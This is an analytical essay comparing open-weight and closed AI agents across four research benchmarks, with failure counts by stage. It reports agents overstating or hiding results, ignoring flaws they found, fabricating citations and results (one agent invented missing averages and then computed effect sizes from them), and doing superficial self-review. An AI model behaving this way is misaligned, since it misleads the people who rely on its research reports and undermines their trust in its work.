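The eight agents that ran AutoResearchEval shared many failures, but their performance differed much more on some parts of the work than on others. A developer deciding whether an open-weight model can handle one stage of a project needs to know which parts those are. The differences are hard to interpret because the closed models in most comparisons are also newer or larger, or run in a different harness. Closed models also aren't always frontier models. GPT-5 mini, for example, is closed, but OpenAI offers it as a smaller, cheaper alternative to its main model.

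### Research writing in models from 2024 and 2025

In EduResearchBench, GPT-5 (August 2025) outscored the open-weight Qwen-2.5-72B (September 2024) in all six modules. The table gives GPT-5's lead in points and in standard deviations of the eight models' scores. The last two columns give the lead over Qwen-2.5 of EduWrite, which started from an open-weight model, and that lead as a share of GPT-5's.

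| Module | GPT-5's lead over Qwen-2.5 | The same lead in standard deviations | EduWrite's lead over Qwen-2.5 | Share of GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theory and survey writing** | 1.21 | 1.7 | 0.32 | 26% |
| **Policy analysis** | 0.96 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 73% |
| **Topic recommendation** | 0.68 | 1.4 | 0.44 | 65% |
| **Qualitative research** | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 9% |
| **Peer review** | 0.62 | 1.0 | −0.08 | None |
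| **Quantitative research** | 0.40 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 38% |

Measured in points, GPT-5's lead is smallest in quantitative research, its own lowest-scoring module. The same is true of Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), which leads Qwen-2.5 by only 0.20 there. All eight models' scores are close together in that module, so these small leads don't show that open-weight models have almost caught up in quantitative research. Measured in standard deviations, GPT-5's leads over Qwen-2.5 and over the average model are both smallest in peer review. The two largest leads on either scale are in policy analysis and theory and survey writing.

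GPT-5 came out nearly a year after Qwen-2.5, and the other general open-weight model, Llama-3-70B, is older still (April 2024). The table therefore doesn't separate the advantage of a closed model from a year of progress across the field.

The test language also matters. Qwen-2.5 beats Llama-3 by about 0.9 points in each of the two modules tested only in Chinese, peer review and theory and survey writing, but by less than 0.5 in each of the others. Meta designed Llama-3 mainly for English, so a developer who treated it as the typical open-weight model would see especially large gaps between frontier and open-weight models in those two modules.

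EduWrite learned from answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and it closes most of the gap with GPT-5 in policy analysis and topic recommendation. But in peer review it scores slightly below Qwen-2.5. Perhaps a model can learn the expected form of a policy analysis from examples more easily than it can learn to find the flaw in an unfamiliar paper. The order of training also seems to matter. In the two-stage training experiment, EduWrite's peer review score fell from 3.72 after the first stage to 3.65 after the second, while its policy score rose from 3.53 to 4.19.

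Only one of the two judges, Doubao, scored EduWrite above GPT-5 on the Chinese policy analysis tasks. EduWrite's newer base model (April 2025) may also account for some of its lead over Qwen-2.5.

### Small open-weight models in planning and reasoning

Guo and colleagues also compared open and closed models on ADRA-Bank, testing each as a planner or reasoner for a research agent. In planning, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) was the best closed model, with an F1 score of 28.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) was the best open-weight model, with 18.8%. When the models reasoned from gold plans and gold evidence, Gemini scored 56.4% and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024), scored 39.3%.

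The best open-weight model trails Gemini by 9.5 points in planning and 17.1 in reasoning, which suggests that open-weight models are further behind in reasoning. But the relative gap is larger in planning, where the best open-weight model reaches 66% of Gemini's score, compared with 70% in reasoning. The two scores measure different things, so neither comparison is clearly right.

Size is a more serious problem for this comparison than age. The open-weight models in the planning test have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and within the Llama family the planning score rises from 10.9% at 1 billion to 18.8% at 8 billion. Much larger open-weight models already existed, and testing one would have shown how much of the gap was due to size.

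Guo and colleagues attribute the low planning scores of the open-weight models to very low recall, but their figures don't support this for the best of these models, Llama-3.1-8B. Its average recall is 22.9%, slightly higher than its precision (22.7%) and almost the same as the 23.2% recall of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Yet its average F1 is 18.8%, compared with Claude's 24.1%.

This can happen when precision and recall differ widely on individual tasks. A plan with only two sub-tasks, both good, has high precision and low recall, while a plan with 30 sub-tasks may have low precision and high recall. Each gets a low F1, but precision and recall look balanced when averaged across both plans. Llama's problem may therefore be that its plans vary too much in length, which a developer might fix with clearer instructions.

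The open-weight models' scores fell more than the closed models' when a reasoning task moved from a single research paper to a review of a whole field. Gemini was the only closed model that scored higher on reviews (60.0%) than on single papers (52.8%).

Gold plans barely helped Search-R1, the weakest agent in the benchmark, built on small open-weight models in 2025. Its accuracy on the true-or-false statements was 29.0% with its own plan and 30.0% with a gold plan, apparently on the same 20 tasks. The four closed agents gained 5 to 11 points. With so few tasks, the difference in gains could be chance, but it could also be that Search-R1 cannot carry out a good plan. In that case, planning could be a bottleneck for the closed agents but not for Search-R1, even though Search-R1's overall results are much worse.

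### Literature search with models of similar age

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SciExplore*, tested open and closed models that came out much closer together. Their benchmark has 103 tasks of four types, all written by experts:

- In database navigation, the model must find an entry in a scientific database from a chain of descriptions, because the experts have removed its name and identifiers.
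- In literature retrieval, it must identify one paper from a vague account of its methods.
- In reference completion, it must restore the missing citations in a scientific paragraph.
- In synthesis, it must build a comparison table from many papers.

The experts kept a question only if human annotators failed to answer it within ten minutes using search engines. The first four systems in the table answered without search, and the last three are research agents that search repeatedly. All scores are percentages, and the last column gives the share of table cells filled in correctly.

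| System | Weights | Date | Database (39 tasks) | Literature (32) | References (14) | Synthesis (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-2.5-72B** | Open | September 2024 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | Open | December 2025 | 20.5 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| **GPT-5.1** | Closed | November 2025 | 17.9 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Closed | November 2025 | 23.1 | 12.5 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
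| **Tongyi DeepResearch** | Open | September 2025 | 43.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 11.1 |
| **Gemini Deep Research** | Closed | December 2025 | 35.9 | 56.3 | 36.6 | 15.6 |
| **OpenAI Deep Research** | Closed | June 2025 | 23.1 | 43.8 | 59.9 | 30.1 |

Without search, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 scored about the same on every type of task. In database navigation, DeepSeek solved eight of the 39 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved seven and Gemini 3 Pro solved nine. Qwen-2.5-72B, the main open-weight model in EduResearchBench, solved only three. On these tasks, the two open-weight models differ more from each other than DeepSeek does from either closed model. DeepSeek-V3.2 is newer and much larger than Qwen-2.5, but the comparison still shows that an old model can be a misleading stand-in for open-weight models in general.

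Gemini 3 Pro has a clearer advantage in synthesis, where it filled in about twice as many cells correctly as DeepSeek. Both models named only about a fifth of the required rows (19% and 20%), so Gemini's advantage seems to come from finding the right value for each cell.

In the published scores, search tools appear to widen the gap between frontier and open-weight models considerably. With search, Gemini 3 Pro's score in literature retrieval rose from 12.5% to 53.1% and GPT-5.1's from 9.4% to 34.4%, while DeepSeek's rose only from 6.3% to 9.4%. But DeepSeek's scores with search match GPT-5.1's without search to two decimal places on three of the four task types, so the table may contain a copying error. The models may also have used different search tools, which would account for some of the difference.

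The research agents had the most uneven results across tasks. Tongyi DeepResearch, which has only 30 billion parameters, solved 17 database tasks, compared with 14 for Gemini Deep Research and nine for OpenAI's agent. Its lead over OpenAI's agent is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller than measured. OpenAI's agent, the oldest of the three, was well ahead in reference completion and synthesis. Tongyi named fewer of the required rows in synthesis (20% against 30%), so part of the gap comes from incomplete searching, unlike the gap between DeepSeek and Gemini.

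Tang and colleagues give OpenAI's agent an overall score of 49.4% and Tongyi 36.9%. Weighting the four task types by their number of tasks would put Tongyi, the open-weight agent, ahead with about 39% to OpenAI's 36%. An economist looking for a data set in a large archive might reasonably prefer Tongyi. One who needs a table of every study on class size should prefer OpenAI's agent, though it would still leave most cells wrong or empty.

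### Failures by stage in newer agents

The models in AutoResearchEval are more recent, all from 2026 except GPT-5 mini (August 2025). *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* doesn't label them as open-weight or closed. DeepSeek, Z.ai (which makes GLM) and MiniMax usually publish the weights of their main models, while Alibaba has kept its Max models closed. On that basis, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 count as open-weight and Qwen3.7-Max as closed.

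Adding up the published counts for the 45 failure patterns gives the following totals for each stage. Each model had 100 runs.

| Model | Planning | Retrieval | Execution | Analysis | Writing | Review | Cross-stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 185 | 164 | 168 | 325 | 209 | 170 | 175 | 1,396 |
| **GLM-5.2** (open) | 182 | 138 | 207 | 290 | 200 | 206 | 187 | 1,410 |
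| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 190 | 159 | 201 | 325 | 220 | 206 | 180 | 1,481 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** (open) | 193 | 154 | 244 | 355 | 231 | 235 | 204 | 1,616 |
| **MiniMax M3** (open) | 195 | 157 | 220 | 356 | 247 | 226 | 216 | 1,617 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 223 | 164 | 246 | 308 | 258 | 266 | 214 | 1,679 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 212 | 146 | 223 | 385 | 291 | 237 | 201 | 1,695 |
| **Qwen3.7-Max** | 220 | 179 | 279 | 353 | 263 | 245 | 279 | 1,818 |

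GLM-5.2 had only 14 more failures than Claude Opus 4.8 over 100 runs and 71 fewer than Claude Sonnet 5. Among the six models that ran in Claude Code, the three open-weight ones averaged 1,548 failures. The two Claude models averaged 1,439, but including Qwen3.7-Max, a weak closed model, raises the closed average to 1,565. The closed models therefore averaged fewer failures than the open-weight ones only if Qwen3.7-Max is excluded.

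The closest comparison to one of frontier and open-weight models is between the Claude models and the three open-weight models. The two groups were nearly level in planning, with an average of 188 failures for the Claude models and 190 for the open-weight models. The open-weight models had slightly fewer failures in retrieval (150 against 162), but 21% more in execution and 18% more in review, although GLM-5.2 tied with Claude Sonnet 5 in review.

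Sorting the same failures by cause shows that engineering failures were 60% more common in the open-weight models than in the Claude models (126 against 79 per 100 runs). Failures of scientific integrity, such as overstating a result, were slightly less common (521 against 534). Claude Opus 4.8 overstated its findings or hid negative results in 86 runs, compared with 72 each for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also reasoned backward from an expected conclusion more often than any other model. A developer switching from an open-weight model to Opus would probably get more reliable code, but would still have to check the claims in its reports.

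GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 have nearly equal totals, but GLM-5.2 failed to deliver usable files or code in 32 of its 100 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in eight. Users therefore may not get as many usable projects from GLM-5.2. Checking that the required files exist and open correctly could help GLM-5.2 more than improving several stages where it fails more often.

A low failure count can even result from worse performance at the same stage. In 60 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash found a serious flaw in its work but reported its conclusion unchanged, while every other model did so in 82 to 92 runs. The judge also found Gemini's self-review superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus, and an agent that finds fewer of its own flaws has fewer chances to ignore one. Superficial review can't fully explain Gemini's lower count, because GPT-5 mini's reviews were superficial even more often and it still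 ignored known flaws in 87 runs.

The judge, Claude Opus 5, belongs to the same family as two of the models it assessed. Its access to code and data should limit any favoritism, but the study used no judge from another company for comparison. Each analysis also had to list a minimum number of problems, which probably made good and bad runs look more alike, so the true differences between models could be larger.

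### Invented evidence and the harness

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* distinguishes unsupported claims, which the agent's own work does not justify, from invented evidence. The first column below adds up five patterns of unsupported claims. The other columns each show one of the three patterns of invented evidence.

| Model | Unsupported claims | Hallucinated evidence in retrieval | Fabricated methods or citations | Invented results |
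|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 288 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| **GLM-5.2** (open) | 288 | 13 | 22 | 6 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 295 | 19 | 27 | 3 |
| **MiniMax M3** (open) | 328 | 23 | 42 | 19 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** (open) | 335 | 16 | 39 | 29 |
| **Qwen3.7-Max** | 350 | 25 | 44 | 36 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 338 | 37 | 58 | 23 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 298 | 61 | 66 | 6 |

The highest count of unsupported claims is only 22% above the lowest, but the total for invented evidence varies almost fourfold, from 34 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 133 for GPT-5 mini. GLM-5.2 is again close to the Claude models, and two closed models have the highest totals, so whether a model is open-weight doesn't explain the variation.

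The harness might explain some of the hallucinated evidence. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two models with the most of it, are also the only two that did not run in Claude Code. They cited real sources that did not support the claim least often (four and seven times, compared with 17 to 29 for the others), as would be expected if they retrieved fewer real sources. The prompt for the open-ended tasks includes an instruction to use WebSearch and WebFetch, which are Claude Code's tools. Other harnesses name their tools differently, which may have made searching harder for these two models. But both are also smaller than Opus, and GPT-5 mini is the oldest of the eight models, so the harness is only one possible cause.

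Among six models that all ran in Claude Code, the number of runs with invented results ranged from three for Opus to 36 for Qwen3.7-Max, so the harness can't be the only reason for the difference. In one of these runs, MiniMax M3 was combining the results of earlier studies when a tool reported that one paper's numbers were in images it couldn't read. The agent made up the missing averages from partial descriptions and assumed baselines, then calculated precise effect sizes from them.

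Even a shared harness may suit some models better than others. Anthropic makes Claude Code and probably trains its models to work well in it, which could explain part of their advantage in engineering. Still, in one run Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model in the background and ended its turn, relying on the harness to resume it later. The session closed before training finished, and the agent submitted no predictions.

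Results from AstaBench suggest that a purpose-built harness can change how models rank. A preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro in Qiushi Engine led the E2E-Bench-Hard leaderboard, ahead of a customized ReAct agent with Claude Opus 4.7. In Claude Code, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 16% more failures than Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmarks and model versions differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness. Running the same two models in both harnesses would take only four sets of runs and would show whether DeepSeek's disadvantage comes from the model or the harness.

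### Gaps that recur

For each benchmark, the table compares one closed model with one open-weight model. The benchmarks use different scales, so the gaps can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark | Models | Largest gap in favor of closed models | Smallest gap, or open-weight lead | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EduResearchBench** | GPT-5 (2025) and Qwen-2.5-72B (2024) | Theory and survey writing, 1.21 points | Quantitative research, 0.40 points | Release date |
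| **ADRA-Bank** | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and the best open-weight model of up to 8 billion parameters (2024) | Reasoning, 17.1 points | Planning, 9.5 points | Model size |
| **SciExplore** | OpenAI Deep Research and Tongyi DeepResearch (both 2025) | Reference completion, 25.5 points | Database navigation, open-weight agent ahead by 20.5 points | Different harnesses and few tasks |
| **AutoResearchEval** | Two Claude models and three open-weight models (all 2026) | Execution, 21% more failures in open-weight models | Retrieval, 7% fewer failures in open-weight models | Anthropic's harness and judge |

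The best-supported weakness of open-weight models is combining many sources. It appears in EduResearchBench's theory and survey writing, ADRA-Bank's review papers and SciExplore's comparison tables. These benchmarks have different tasks and confounds, so a single benchmark flaw is less likely to explain the pattern. But all the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. The newer open-weight models in AutoResearchEval had no more retrieval failures than Claude, although that count covers mistakes in finding and citing sources and is weak evidence of how well the agents combined them.

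Gaps also tend to look small where every model does badly. Examples include quantitative research in EduResearchBench, planning in ADRA-Bank, and AutoResearchEval, where all eight agents often planned to measure the wrong thing. A small gap in such a module is a poor reason to choose the cheaper model, because neither may be good enough. Scores on SciExplore's synthesis tasks are also low, but the gap there is large, with OpenAI's agent filling in almost three times as many cells correctly as Tongyi.

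Other findings depend on a single study. Only SciExplore shows an open-weight agent ahead in database navigation, and only AutoResearchEval, with one run per task, shows the gaps in execution and file delivery. Only EduWrite provides evidence that training on closed models' answers narrows some gaps more than others. None of the four benchmarks includes the strongest models of late 2026. The engineering gap may change first, since developers can automatically check whether code runs and files open, and can train their models on the results.
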